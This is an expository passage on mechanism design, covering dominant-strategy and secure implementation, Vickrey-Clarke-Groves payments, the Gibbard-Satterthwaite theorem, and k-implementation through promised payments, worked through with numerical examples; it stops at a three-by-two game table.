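A direct mechanism reproduces the outcomes of the original but may reveal more. A shop that posts a price learns only whether a buyer's valuation exceeds it, while in the equivalent direct mechanism the buyer reports the valuation. This difference matters to a designer who uses the messages to learn about the population. Feng and Liu (2026), in *Stable Mechanisms*, study such designers and represent each mechanism as a direct one combined with a filter that adds noise to the reports. They find that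 a seller can keep charging a price that is best only among nearby prices, because sales at that price never produce the data that would reveal a better one.

### The second-price auction

In 1961, William Vickrey analysed the sealed-bid second-price auction, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. The target is to give the item to the bidder who values it most.

Consider a bidder who values the item at 10, and let r be the highest bid by anyone else.

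- If r is below 10, a bid of 10 wins and gains 10 − r. Any other winning bid gains the same amount, because the price is still r. A bid below r loses and gains nothing.
- If r is above 10, a bid of 10 loses and gains nothing. The only way to win is to bid above r, which means paying more than 10 for an item worth 10.
- If r is exactly 10, the bidder gains nothing whether they win or lose.

A bid of 10 is therefore at least as good as any other bid, whatever the other bidders do. It also weakly dominates each alternative. For example, a bid of 8 does worse when r is 9, and a bid of 12 does worse when r is 11.

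| Highest rival bid | Gain from bidding 8 | Gain from bidding 10 | Gain from bidding 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ties in the first and last rows show that a bid of 10 is not strictly dominant. If there is no upper limit on bids, no bid strictly dominates another, since any two bids both lose to a high enough rival bid. A designer who assumes only that bidders avoid strictly dominated strategies then cannot rule out any bid.

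Truthful bidding is dominant in a second-price auction because a bidder's own bid determines whether they win but not what they pay. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid, a bidder who values the item at 10 gains nothing by bidding 10, win or lose. If the highest rival bid r is below 10, their best bid is just above r, so they have to guess r.

### Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments

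Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended the idea to other decisions in the early 1970s. Suppose a player's payoff is the value they place on the decision plus any money they receive, an assumption economists call quasi-linear preferences. The designer asks for everyone's values and takes the decision y with the largest social surplus, which is the sum of the reported values minus the cost c(y). Player i then receives the transfer

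t_i = (the other players' reported values for y) − c(y) + φ_i,

where φ_i may depend on the others' reports but not on player i's own. A negative transfer is a payment to the designer.

With this transfer, player i's payoff is their own true value for y, plus the others' reported values, minus the cost, plus a term they cannot influence. If player i is honest, the designer chooses y to maximise this total, so a lie cannot increase player i's payoff. The second-price auction is the special case in which φ_i is minus the highest bid among the others. The winner then pays that bid, and the losers pay nothing.

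Suppose a road costs 100 and three residents, Dana, Eli and Fay, value it at 50, 40 and 25. Their total value is 115, so the town should build it. If the residents shared the cost equally, Fay would pay about 33 for something worth 25 to her. She could stop the road by reporting 0, which would bring the reported total down to 90.

In the version called the pivotal mechanism, the town charges a resident only if their report changes whether the town builds. The charge is the part of the cost that the others' reported values do not cover.

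| Resident | Value | Others' total | Payment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 50 | 65 | 35 | 15 |
| Eli | 40 | 75 | 25 | 15 |
| Fay | 25 | 90 | 10 | 15 |

The other two reports set Fay's price at 10. If she reports 10 or more, the road is built and she pays 10. If she reports less, it is not built. The road is worth 25 to her, so she does better by reporting honestly. If it were worth 5, honesty would still be best, because she would rather go without the road than pay 10 for it.

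The residents pay 70 in total, and the town must find the other 30 elsewhere. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed that no choice of the terms φ_i makes the payments balance at every type profile. Dasgupta and colleagues prove the first half of the argument, that when a player's value can be any number, every strategy-proof rule that builds exactly when the total value covers the cost must use transfers of the form above.

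With two residents, the budget balances only if φ_1 + φ_2 equals minus the surplus from the road, or zero when there is no road. φ_1 depends only on the second resident's report, and φ_2 only on the first's. If the road costs 100 and each resident values it at 60 or 30, there are four possible profiles. The town builds only if both values are 60, and the surplus is then 20.

| First resident | Second resident | Required φ_1 + φ_2 |
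|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | −20 |
| 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 60 | 30 | 0 |
| 30 | 60 | 0 |

The first two rows together contain each resident's φ once for a report of 60 and once for a report of 30, and so do the last two rows. Both pairs should therefore have the same sum, but one adds up to −20 and the other to 0. For n residents, the same contradiction arises among 2^n profiles chosen so that the road is worth building at only one of them.

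A designer who wants a balanced budget must therefore either give up dominant strategies or sometimes make the wrong decision about the road. Carroll notes that the Bayesian approach allows balanced budgets for public projects.

The payments also don't prevent collusion. If Dana and Eli both report 100, the road would be built even if one of them withdrew support, so neither pays anything. Neither would have gained by exaggerating alone. Dasgupta and colleagues report a further theorem of Green and Laffont that no rule that makes efficient decisions on such a project can make honesty dominant for groups as well as for individuals.

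### Voting without payments

Transfers make these positive results possible. When the designer cannot use money and players may have any preferences, almost nothing passes the test. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved the central result. Suppose that

- a rule selects a single outcome at every profile, without using chance,
- at least three outcomes can win, and
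- each voter may have any ranking of the outcomes.

The rule is then strategy-proof only if it is dictatorial, that is, if one fixed voter always gets their favourite among the outcomes that can win. Gibbard's version covers every mechanism, whatever messages it uses. Only trivial mechanisms give each player a dominant strategy under all possible preferences.

Under plurality voting, a voter can sometimes gain by voting dishonestly. In one example with nine voters, four rank a first, four rank b first, and the ninth prefers c to b and b to a. If a wins ties, an honest vote for c elects a, the ninth voter's least favourite outcome, whereas a vote for b elects b. With only two outcomes, majority voting avoids this problem because nobody gains by voting for the outcome they like less.

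Ninjbat (2018), in *A Missing Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem*, gives a short proof based on decisive groups. A group of voters is decisive if an outcome wins whenever every member ranks it first. Ninjbat assumes unanimity, meaning that the group of all voters is decisive. Any strategy-proof rule under which every outcome can win satisfies this assumption. The proof shrinks the decisive group to one voter in three steps.

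1. If every voter's favourite is either a or b, the winner is a or b.
2. Suppose a wins at some profile where the members of a group all rank a first and everyone else ranks it last. Then the group is decisive. If an outsider could make a lose by submitting a different ranking, they would do so, because they like every other outcome better. If a member could make a lose by submitting a different ranking with a still on top, a member who truly held that ranking would gain by reporting the old one. So a wins whenever the group ranks it first, whatever the others report. A similar argument, which uses a third outcome, extends this to every outcome.
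3. A decisive group with two or more members contains a smaller decisive group. Let one member rank a first and b last, and let the other members rank b first and a last. Let the outsiders rank a first and b last. By the first step, a or b wins. If b wins, everyone except the other members ranks it last, so by the second step they are decisive without the one who left. If a wins, Ninjbat brings in a third outcome c and changes the other voters' rankings one at a time until everyone but the single member ranks a last. Strategy-proofness keeps a the winner throughout, so that member is decisive alone.

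If we start from the set of all voters and repeat the third step, we end with a single decisive voter, who is the dictator. The second and third steps require a third outcome, so the theorem does not apply to votes between two options.

Others have proved the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem through Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which concerns methods for combining individual rankings into one social ranking. Reny (2001), in *Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem*, gives a single proof of both results. Nipkow (2009), in *Social Choice Theory in HOL*, derives the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from Arrow's in a computer-checked proof.

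The theorem guarantees a successful lie at some profile but does not establish how common such profiles are. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) shows that in elections with three candidates, a random lie by a random voter succeeds with non-negligible probability unless the rule is close to a dictatorship or one of the candidates almost never wins.

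The designer may be able to avoid the theorem's conclusion by relaxing one of its conditions. If the designer allows chance, choosing the favourite outcome of a randomly drawn voter is strategy-proof, though a voter with unusual tastes may then decide for everyone. If the designer knows that preferences are single-peaked, honesty can be dominant without a dictator. Single-peaked means that the outcomes lie on a line and each voter likes outcomes less as they move away from the voter's ideal point in either direction. With an odd number of voters, selecting the median reported ideal point is then strategy-proof. A voter whose ideal point lies below the median can change the result only by reporting a point above it, which moves the median further away.

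Restricting preferences does not always prevent dictatorship. Dasgupta and colleagues consider two consumers who divide fixed stocks of two or more goods. Each cares only about their own share, always wants more, and prefers mixtures to extremes. In this setting, any strategy-proof rule that always gives a Pareto-efficient division makes one consumer a dictator, who receives everything.

### Other dominant strategies and other equilibria

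Passing the test establishes only truthful implementation, so players may still reach a bad outcome in two ways. Only one of these can occur in the second-price auction.

The first danger is that a lie may also be dominant and lead to a different outcome. This cannot happen if players are never indifferent between outcomes, but losing bidders in an auction do not care what the winner pays. *Secure implementation* (Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato, 2007) shows that all dominant strategies of a direct mechanism lead to the target if and only if the rule is strategy-proof and weakly non-bossy. Weak non-bossiness means that if a player can change the outcome by lying, the lie must give that player a different payoff from honesty against at least one combination of the others' reports. When honesty and a lie are both dominant, they always give the player the same payoff, so under this condition the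 lie cannot change the outcome. The second-price auction meets the condition, because an honest bid and a false one give different payoffs when the highest rival bid lies between them.

When a direct mechanism fails this condition, a designer can sometimes fix this by adding strategies that nobody uses. *Implementation in Dominant Strategies under Complete and Incomplete Information* (Repullo, 1985) gives an example with two players, two possible types each, and four outcomes.

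| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | a | b | b |
| **Row 2** | c | d | c |
| **Row 3** | c | b | a |

When both players have their first type, the target is a. The row player then gets 4 from b or d and 2 from a or c, while the column player gets 4 from c or d and 2 from a or b. Their only dominant strategies are Row 1 and Column 1, which give a. For the second types, the only dominant strategies are Row 2 and Column 2. Neither player ever has a reason to choose Row 3 or Column 3.

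The direct mechanism drops Row 3 and Column 3, which are unused and serve only to break ties. Without Column 3, the row player of the first type gets the same payoff from Row 1 as from Row 2, either 2 or 4 depending on the column, so both rows are dominant. The same is true of the column player's two strategies. If both players choose their second strategy, the outcome is d, which is outside the target and which both prefer to a.

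The larger mechanism may still lead to the bad outcome. In the full table, Row 2 with Column 2 is a Nash equilibrium for the first types, since neither player can get more than 4. More generally, Repullo proves that whenever the direct mechanism has a bad outcome in dominant strategies, the larger mechanism has a Nash equilibrium with the same outcome if players know each other's types, and a Bayesian equilibrium with it if they do not. Whatever might lead players to choose the wrong dominant strategy in the direct mechanism might therefore lead them to the bad equilibrium in the larger one.

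The second danger is bad equilibria, and the second-price auction does have them. Suppose one bidder values the item at 6 and bids 20, and another values it at 10 and bids 0. The first bidder wins, pays nothing and gains 6, the most the auction could give them. The second could win only by bidding more than 20 and paying 20 for an item worth 10. Neither can do better, so this is a Nash equilibrium in which the bidder who values the item less wins. The same is true whenever the bidder with value 6 bids above 10 and the other bids below 6.

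Both bids are weakly dominated, so cautious bidders would not make them, but the equilibrium survives if each bidder is sure of what the other will bid. Saijo and colleagues also cite laboratory experiments on second-price auctions and pivotal mechanisms in which very few subjects reported their true values.

### Secure implementation

Repullo concluded that designers should require implementation in Nash or Bayesian equilibrium, and use dominant strategies only to show that a suitable direct mechanism exists. Saijo and colleagues agree that bad equilibria are a problem, but they object that a player without a dominant strategy has to predict what the others will do and may get it wrong. They therefore say that a mechanism securely implements f if, at every type profile, some profile of dominant strategies gives the target outcome and every Nash equilibrium does too.

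A rule can meet this standard if and only if it is strategy-proof and has what Saijo and colleagues call the rectangular property. Let θ be the true types and θ̃ a profile of reports. The rectangular property requires f(θ̃) = f(θ) whenever each player, taking the others' reports in θ̃ as given, is indifferent between the report in θ̃ and the truth.

In a strategy-proof direct mechanism, telling the truth is always a best reply, so a false report is a best reply only if it does equally well. The Nash equilibria are therefore exactly the report profiles at which every player is indifferent between their report and the truth, and the rectangular property requires all of them to give the right outcome. Saijo and colleagues prove that an indirect mechanism cannot succeed where the direct one fails, so a designer needs to check only the direct one. In the auction, the bidder with value 6 does equally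 well by bidding 20 or 6 against a bid of 0, and the bidder with value 10 does equally well by bidding 0 or 10 against a bid of 20. The auction violates the rectangular property because the reports (20, 0) and (6, 10) should then give the same outcome, but they give different winners.

If a rule has both properties, its direct mechanism also gives the right outcome in every Bayesian equilibrium, whatever the players believe about one another, as long as no player's beliefs rule out the true type profile.

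Saijo and colleagues prove that, for a yes-or-no project with transfers where values can be any number, no securely implementable rule always makes the efficient decision, even if the budget need not balance. The road example has a bad equilibrium in which Dana, Eli and Fay all report 0. Any one of them who raised their report enough to get the road built would have to pay the full 100, so nobody changes their report and the town does not build a road worth 115.

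The results are no better for single-peaked voting without payments. Suppose three voters all have an ideal point of 0.8 but report 0.2. No single voter can move the median, so these reports are an equilibrium in which 0.2 wins. Every securely implementable function in this setting is dictatorial over the outcomes it can select. A rule that allows several acceptable outcomes can avoid a dictator, but only if some of those outcomes are Pareto inefficient. An example is a veto rule, which always accepts the status quo and accepts a change only if nobody objects.

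Secure implementation is much easier when the decision can vary continuously and the designer can use money. Suppose two flatmates share a thermostat, and each one's loss is the square of the difference between the chosen temperature and their ideal. Their ideals are 18 and 22 degrees. The efficient temperature is the average, 20, and a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule charges each flatmate the other's loss. If both report honestly, the first flatmate loses 4 from the temperature and pays 4, for a total of 8. By reporting 14, they could lower the average to 18 and lose nothing from the temperature, but they would pay 16. Any false report moves the average and leaves the liar worse off, whatever the other flatmate reports. Honesty is therefore strictly dominant, and the only Nash equilibrium is the honest one. Saijo and colleagues show that Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rules are secure for a wide class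 of divisible public goods.

Security does not require strict dominance, as the example of dividing a cake shows. Each person values a larger share more, but each additional slice adds less, and people differ in how much they like cake. Someone with a low value may receive no cake and could report a slightly different value without changing anything. If the terms φ_i are constants, every Nash equilibrium still gives the efficient division, provided tastes are similar enough that efficiency never gives one person the whole cake. If efficiency sometimes does give one person the whole cake, the auction's bad equilibrium can return, with one person exaggerating and taking everything while the others report very low values.

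## Paying players to make one strategy profile dominant

In k-implementation, the interested party can influence the game only by promising the players non-negative payments. Unlike the designers of auctions and road-building rules, it cannot write the rules of the game or charge the players. Its promises can still make any strategy profile it chooses dominant, sometimes without it paying anything.

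As before, the party sees the players' choices, and the players believe its promises and avoid weakly dominated strategies. Monderer and Tennenholtz measure payoffs in money, so a payment adds to a player's payoff. In *Cost and Complexity of Harnessing Games with Payments*, Eidenbenz, Pignolet and colleagues (2011) also assume that players do not collude.

### A congestion game

Monderer and Tennenholtz introduce the idea with an example in which two players each choose between a fast and a slow service, such as two communication lines. A player alone on the fast service gets 6, and a player alone on the slow one gets 4. If both choose the same service, each gets half of what a lone user would get.

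| | Player 2: Fast | Player 2: Slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Fast** | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| **Player 1: Slow** | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

Each player wants the service the other is not using, so neither has a dominant strategy and both could end up on the same service. Suppose the party wants Player 1 on the fast service and Player 2 on the slow one. It promises Player 1 a payment of 10 if both use the fast service, and Player 2 a payment of 10 if both use the slow one.

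| | Player 2: Fast | Player 2: Slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Fast** | 13, 3 | 6, 4 |
| **Player 1: Slow** | 4, 6 | 2, 12 |

Fast is now strictly dominant for Player 1, who gets 13 rather than 4 if Player 2 chooses Fast, and 6 rather than 2 if Player 2 chooses Slow. Slow is strictly dominant for Player 2, who gets 4 rather than 3 if Player 1 chooses Fast, and 12 rather than 6 if Player 1 chooses Slow. Player 1 therefore chooses Fast and Player 2 chooses Slow, so the party owes neither payment.

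Game theorists call such promises off-path because they apply only to outcomes that do not occur if the players behave as predicted. Eidenbenz and colleagues compare them to insurance. Player 1 can safely choose the fast service because the party would compensate them if Player 2 chose it too.

### The price of a profile

Let U_i(x) be player i's payoff at profile x and V_i(x) the payment the party promises them there. Let z be the target profile, z_i player i's part in it, and z_−i everyone else's part. The most that player i could gain by deviating alone from z is

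d_i(z) = max over x_i of [U_i(x_i, z_−i) − U_i(z)].

The gain d_i(z) is never negative, because x_i can be z_i itself. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that in a finite game where every player has at least two strategies, the price of z is the sum of these gains, k(z) = d_1(z) + … + d_n(z).

To see that no promises can be cheaper, suppose V implements z. Each z_i is then player i's only undominated strategy. In a finite game, some undominated strategy dominates every dominated one, so z_i dominates all of player i's other strategies. It must therefore be at least as good as any x_i when the others play z_−i:

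U_i(z) + V_i(z) ≥ U_i(x_i, z_−i) + V_i(x_i, z_−i) ≥ U_i(x_i, z_−i).

The last step holds because payments are never negative. It follows that V_i(z) is at least d_i(z) for every player.

The following promises achieve this bound. The party pays player i nothing for playing anything other than z_i. For playing z_i, it pays them d_i(z) if everyone else plays z_−i, and more than the largest difference between any two of their payoffs in the game if anyone else deviates. Then z_i is at least as good as any other strategy when the others play z_−i and strictly better when anyone else deviates, so it weakly dominates every other strategy. At z the party pays d_i(z) to each player i.

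Only deviations from z itself affect the price, since off-path promises deal with all the others for free. The formula gives these prices in the congestion game:

| Target | Player 1's gain from deviating | Player 2's gain from deviating | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| One on each service | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both on fast | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both on slow | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The party must pay each player 4 to put both on the slow service, because either could move to the fast service and get 6 instead of 2. If the party could fine players, it could get this outcome for free by threatening to fine anyone who moved.

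The proof needs a finite game. Monderer and Tennenholtz describe an infinite game in which Player 1 can choose z_1 or any number strictly between 0 and 1. Choosing a number gives a payoff equal to that number. If z_1 gives 0.5 against one of Player 2's strategies and 10 against the other, z_1 is Player 1's only undominated strategy, since every number is dominated by a higher one. But z_1 is not dominant, because 0.9 does better against the first of Player 2's strategies. The price formula still holds in infinite games with compact strategy sets and continuous payoffs.

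### Equilibria cost nothing

A profile z is a Nash equilibrium exactly when no player can gain by deviating alone, that is, when every d_i(z) is zero. Implementing a profile therefore costs nothing if and only if it is a Nash equilibrium. Eidenbenz and colleagues note earlier related results in economics by Philip Dybvig and Chester Spatt (1983), Ilya Segal (1999) and Ran Spiegler (2000).

The party may also choose an equilibrium that is bad for the players. Eidenbenz and colleagues illustrate this with two arrested bank robbers, each of whom can stay silent, testify against the other, or confess to the robbery. Each robber's payoff is the number of years saved out of a possible four-year sentence.

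| | Silent | Testify | Confess |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Silent** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **Testify** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Confess** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Testifying weakly dominates both other strategies, so both robbers testify and serve three years each. But both confessing is also a Nash equilibrium, since once one robber confesses, the other serves four years whatever he does. The police chief can therefore get both to confess without paying anything. He promises each robber two years off his sentence if he confesses while the other testifies, and freedom plus a reward worth one more year if he confesses while the other stays silent. Confessing now gives a robber 5 if the other stays silent, 2 if he testifies and 0 if he confesses, while testifying gives 4, 1 and 0. Both robbers therefore confess and serve four years each, and the chief owes them nothing.

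Their boss, Al Capone, would prefer both to stay silent, but if both did, either could cut his sentence by a year by testifying. Capone therefore promises each robber money worth one year in prison if both stay silent, and money worth two years to a robber who stays silent while the other testifies. The robbers then serve one year each instead of three, so Capone spends two years' worth of money to save four years of prison. Eidenbenz and colleagues call the net benefit of two years the leverage of the outcome.

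The party can also make the bad equilibria of the second-price auction dominant at no cost. Suppose bids are whole numbers up to some limit, and the party knows that the bidders value the item at 6 and 10. It can make bidding 20 dominant for the first bidder and bidding 0 dominant for the second, so that the bidder who values the item less wins.

### Ties and strict dominance

These prices assume that players avoid weakly dominated strategies. If the party can rely on players only to avoid strictly dominated ones, it must make z_i strictly better than every alternative, even when the others play z_−i. This costs nothing extra if every player would lose by deviating alone, as in the congestion game when the players split up. Otherwise, some player would do as well by deviating as by playing z_i and receiving d_i(z), so the party has to pay that player slightly more than d_i(z).

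To make a profile z strictly dominant, the party must pay more than k(z), but the excess can be as small as it likes. The police chief, for example, would have to give each robber something when both confess, even if it were only an hour off the sentence. The price is still k(z), because Monderer and Tennenholtz define it as the greatest lower bound of the possible costs. For this reason, *Complexity and Algorithms of K-implementation* (Deng, Tang and Zheng, 2016) treats weak and strict dominance as equivalent. It also proves that finding the cheapest promises for a set of profiles is computationally hard.

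The difference matters for players who learn by playing a game repeatedly. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) studies a mediator who watches a repeated game and can pay players after each round. It assumes only that each player's regret per round becomes negligible, where regret is how much more the player would have earned over all the rounds by sticking to the best single strategy. Such a player can keep using a strategy that ties with the target, so weak dominance is not enough. The mediator therefore adds a small bonus α for following the target.

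A player receives this bonus in every round in which they follow the target. While some players are still deviating, the others also receive the off-path payments. A smaller α reduces the cost of the bonus but leaves players more room to deviate. If regret grows like the square root of the number of rounds T, Zhang and colleagues' choice of α lets both the average payment and the distance from the target shrink at a rate of T^(−1/4).

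The total payment still grows without limit, and Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed total budget is enough for every game. Players can stay at an inferior equilibrium unless the mediator's offers move them away from it, and in their example the mediator pays more than 1/2 each time this happens. Once the budget has run out, the players can return to the inferior equilibrium and stay there. So implementing an equilibrium can be expensive when players have to learn which strategies are dominant, even if it would be free when they recognise dominance immediately.

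### What the party can observe

An observer usually sees only the action a randomising player ends up taking, not the probabilities the player chose. If the party can see those probabilities, it can also implement a mixed-strategy equilibrium at no cost. Monderer and Tennenholtz give the example of a system administrator who runs the algorithms that users submit and can therefore read the code.

If the party sees only actions, it can do the randomising itself. It draws a strategy for each player from the equilibrium probabilities and privately recommends it to that player. It also promises a payment to any player who follows the recommendation when somebody else does not. A payment of 2M + 1 is enough, where M is an upper limit on the absolute value of the payoffs. Following the recommendation is then a dominant strategy, and when everyone does so, the party pays nothing.

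The same device works for any correlated equilibrium, in which players receive randomly drawn, possibly linked recommendations that each wants to follow if the others do. In the mixed equilibrium of the congestion game, each player chooses the fast service with probability 4/5 and gets 3.6 on average, less than either gets when they split up. The party can raise each player's average to 5, again at no cost to itself, by tossing a coin to decide who gets the fast service and telling each player where to go. Zhang and colleagues show that in some games whose best equilibrium is mixed, payments alone cannot steer learning players to it, so recommendations are sometimes necessary.

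In games where players move in sequence, the party paying the players may see what they did but not what they would have done in situations that never arose. Zhang and colleagues construct a game in which n players each choose Stag or Hare. The best equilibrium is for everyone to choose Stag, but everyone choosing Hare is also an equilibrium. Chance decides whether one player moves alone or everyone moves in turn until somebody chooses Hare.

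Suppose everyone is playing Hare, and the mediator wants to reward one player for switching to Stag. If that player moves alone, the mediator cannot tell what the others would have done, so it would still have to pay the reward once everyone played Stag. The mediator can avoid this only by rewarding the player when they move first and choose Stag and the next player chooses Hare. A player moves alone n times as often as they move first in a sequence, so the reward must exceed n/2 to make up for the loss from playing Stag. No fixed cap on payments therefore works for every such game. Zhang and colleagues show that steering becomes possible again if the cap can rise with the number of rounds.

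### Hidden types

The party faces a harder problem when it doesn't know the players' types. In an example by Monderer and Tennenholtz, Player 1 has two possible types and chooses between U and D. When Player 2 chooses L, Player 1's payoffs are as follows.

| Player 1's type | U | D | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0 | 7 | U |
| t | 5 | 4 | D |

The target is an ex post equilibrium, meaning that at every combination of types, each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies. This is possible because, in equilibrium, Player 2 does not choose L in the cases where U and D are wrong for Player 1. To make the target dominant, the party must also give Player 1 the right incentives when Player 2 chooses L.

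The party sees the choices but not Player 1's type, so it has to promise both types the same payments. Let x and y be the payments for U and D against L. Type s will choose U only if x ≥ 7 + y, and type t will choose D only if 5 + x ≤ 4 + y. No payments satisfy both conditions, because the first requires x > y and the second requires y > x.

Without payments, U is worth 7 less than D to type s and 1 more than D to type t. Payments change this difference by the same amount for both types, so type t always has a stronger incentive than type s to choose U. The target has type s choose U and type t choose D, so no payments can implement it, even though it is an equilibrium. But when the party knows the payoffs, it can implement any profile by offering large enough payments.

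Hidden types are less of a problem when the party can tell from the players' actions that someone has deviated. Monderer and Tennenholtz show this for auctions of several goods with Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments. Honest bidders have to report a value for every combination of goods, but in some equilibria they treat some goods as fixed packages and send much shorter reports. The party cannot tell whether the reported values are honest, but it can tell whether a report respects the packages. It promises a large payment to every bidder whose report respects them if another bidder's report does not.

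A bidder could still report false values for the packages. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that this never helps the bidder if the auction never gives bidders goods that add nothing to their reported values and the family of packages meets certain conditions. The equilibrium can then be implemented at no cost. If the auction does give bidders such goods, a false report can be profitable.

### Promises made by the players

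Anderson, Shoham and Altman studied internal implementation, in which one of the players makes the promises and takes their own payoff into account. This player cannot pay themselves to follow the target, but can make their other strategies less attractive by promising to pay someone else after using any of them.

Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, illustrate this with two drivers heading towards each other.

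| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Straight** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The best total payoff is 3, when the first driver swerves and the second goes straight. An outside party could secure this outcome for free, since it is an equilibrium. The first driver prefers the other equilibrium, and so promises to pay the second driver 20 if the best outcome occurs. Swerving would then give the first driver −19 when the second goes straight, so going straight becomes dominant. The second driver sees this and swerves. The first driver gets 2 instead of 1 and never has to pay, but the total payoff falls from 3 to 2.

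A player who accepts the smallest sufficient payment can also end up worse off. In another game from Geffner and colleagues, both players get 0 if they both choose A, and each gets −2 if they choose differently. If both choose B, the first gets 10 and the second −3. Without payments they both choose A, because A is strictly dominant for the second player. Getting both to choose B costs only 1, the second player's gain from deviating. The first player could promise the second 1 if both choose B, plus an off-path payment of 3 if only the second does. B becomes dominant for the second player, who ends up with −2 instead of 0, while the first gets 9. The price formula includes only what a player could gain by deviating alone, which may be less than what they lose from the change of outcome.

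When several players can promise payments, each can try to shift the outcome in their own favour. Geffner and colleagues report a result by Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie that a game with an efficient equilibrium can have only inefficient ones once everyone can make such promises. Geffner and colleagues address this by limiting how much each player can promise in one round and continuing to another round only if everyone agrees. In the last example, with a limit of 1 per round, the first player can promise in each of six rounds to pay 1 more if both choose B, which leaves the first player with 4 and the second with 3. If the first player tries to stop early, the second can fall back on A. This is an equilibrium result, so each player needs to expect the others to behave as it describes, which a dominant strategy would not require.

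The order in which players promise payments can also matter. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (Geffner, 2026) studies an informed adviser and a person who acts on the advice, such as a shopkeeper who knows whether a product is defective and a customer deciding whether to buy it. A promised refund costs the shopkeeper nothing if they recommend only sound products, so whether the payment is off-path depends on the advice they later give. If both sides choose their promises at the same time, the total payoff can be lower than in every equilibrium of the game without promises.

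### Doubt, mistakes and collusion

The party's promises have no effect if nobody believes them. The players then face the original game. If the target was an equilibrium of that game, it remains one but is no longer dominant. In the congestion game, the players may again end up on the same service.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) point out that anyone who observes the outcome of a game can check whether a player has kept a promise to pay. Courts can therefore enforce such promises through contracts, and a player who breaks one can lose their reputation. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* considers being able to check this close to necessary for any outside enforcement.

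Promises may work even if the players only partly believe them. Suppose the players in the congestion game care about their expected payoff and think the party will pay with probability p. A promise of 10 is then worth 10p. Player 1 still finds the fast service dominant if 3 + 10p is at least 4, so p must be at least 0.1. Player 2 needs 2 + 10p to be at least 6, so p must be at least 0.4. If the players have more doubt, the party can promise more, which costs nothing as long as both follow the target. If the target is not an equilibrium, doubt increases the amount the party actually pays. To get both players to use the fast service when p is 1/2, the party must promise each of them 2 instead of 1, so it pays 4 in total instead of 2 if it keeps its word.

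If only one player believes the party, the promises can become expensive. Player 1 might trust the party and choose the fast service, while Player 2 ignores its promise and also chooses the fast service. The party then owes Player 1 the 10 it never expected to pay. Monderer and Tennenholtz note that system failures can have the same effect. If Player 2's request went to the fast service by mistake once in a hundred rounds, a promise of 10 would cost the party 0.1 per round on average.

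Large promises also make collusion more attractive. If both players use the fast service, they receive 6 between them plus the promised 10, a total of 16, compared with 10 if they split up, so they could agree to do this and share the money. Collusion on the fast service is profitable only if the promise to Player 1 exceeds 4, and collusion on the slow service only if the promise to Player 2 exceeds 6. Promises of 1 and 4 make the target weakly dominant for players who fully trust the party, without giving them a reason to collude. But a party that does not know how much the players trust it may be unable to both persuade them and prevent collusion. If Player 2 thinks the probability of payment is below two-thirds, the party must promise more than 6 to persuade them, which would give players with full trust a reason to collude.

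## Implementing a set of strategies exactly

The price formula for a single profile gives the cost of leaving each player only one undominated strategy. Many targets are instead sets of profiles. For example, a network manager may want everybody to avoid one overloaded line but not care which other lines they use. With such a target, the party has to decide whether it only wants the players to stay inside the set or also wants every strategy in the set to be undominated.

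### Two standards

Let X*(V) be the set of weakly undominated profiles in the game with the promised payments V added. As before, V implements a target O if X*(V) is non-empty and lies inside O, and implements it exactly if X*(V) = O. The cost of V is the largest total that the party could owe at any profile in X*(V). Let k(O) be the lowest cost of implementing O, and k*(O) the lowest cost of implementing it exactly.

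Implementation and exact implementation are the same when O contains one profile. For larger targets, payments V that implement O also exactly implement a subset of O, namely X*(V). So k(O) is the lowest value of k*(O′) over all subsets O′ of O, and implementing O exactly costs at least k(O).

The party can implement a set exactly only if it is a product O_1 × … × O_n, which contains every combination of the players' desired strategies. Eidenbenz and colleagues call such sets rectangular. The condition is necessary because whether a strategy is undominated depends on that player's own payoffs, so X*(V) contains every combination of the players' undominated strategies. In the congestion game, "one player on each service" is not a product. If both services are undominated for both players, the players may also both choose the fast one. The party can implement this target for nothing by picking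 one of its two profiles, but not exactly.

Implementing a set of strategy profiles can cost less than implementing any single profile in it. Suppose the target contains two strategies for each player, and Player 1 gets 10 when the players' choices match while Player 2 gets 10 when they differ. At each of the four profiles, one player would gain 10 by switching, so implementing any one of them costs 10. If neither player already has a reason to use a strategy outside the target, implementing the whole set costs nothing. Eidenbenz and colleagues give a game in which each of four profiles costs 11 to implement alone and the whole set costs 2, and they note that the gap can be arbitrarily large.

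The party gets these savings without asking for exactness. Monderer and Tennenholtz ask for it to preserve the players' freedom. They compare exact implementation to designing laws for a group, where the aim is to secure the desired behaviour with as few restrictions as possible. They also favoured it because they believed it was much easier to compute, which turned out to be wrong.

### A three-by-two game

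Chen, Layegh Khavidaki and colleagues study both standards in *Game Implementation* (2023). The full version of the paper (2022) contains a small game that shows how they differ. Player 1's payoff comes first.

| | t1 | t2 |
|---|---|---|
| **s1** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **s2** | 2, 1 | 0, 1 |
| **s3** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

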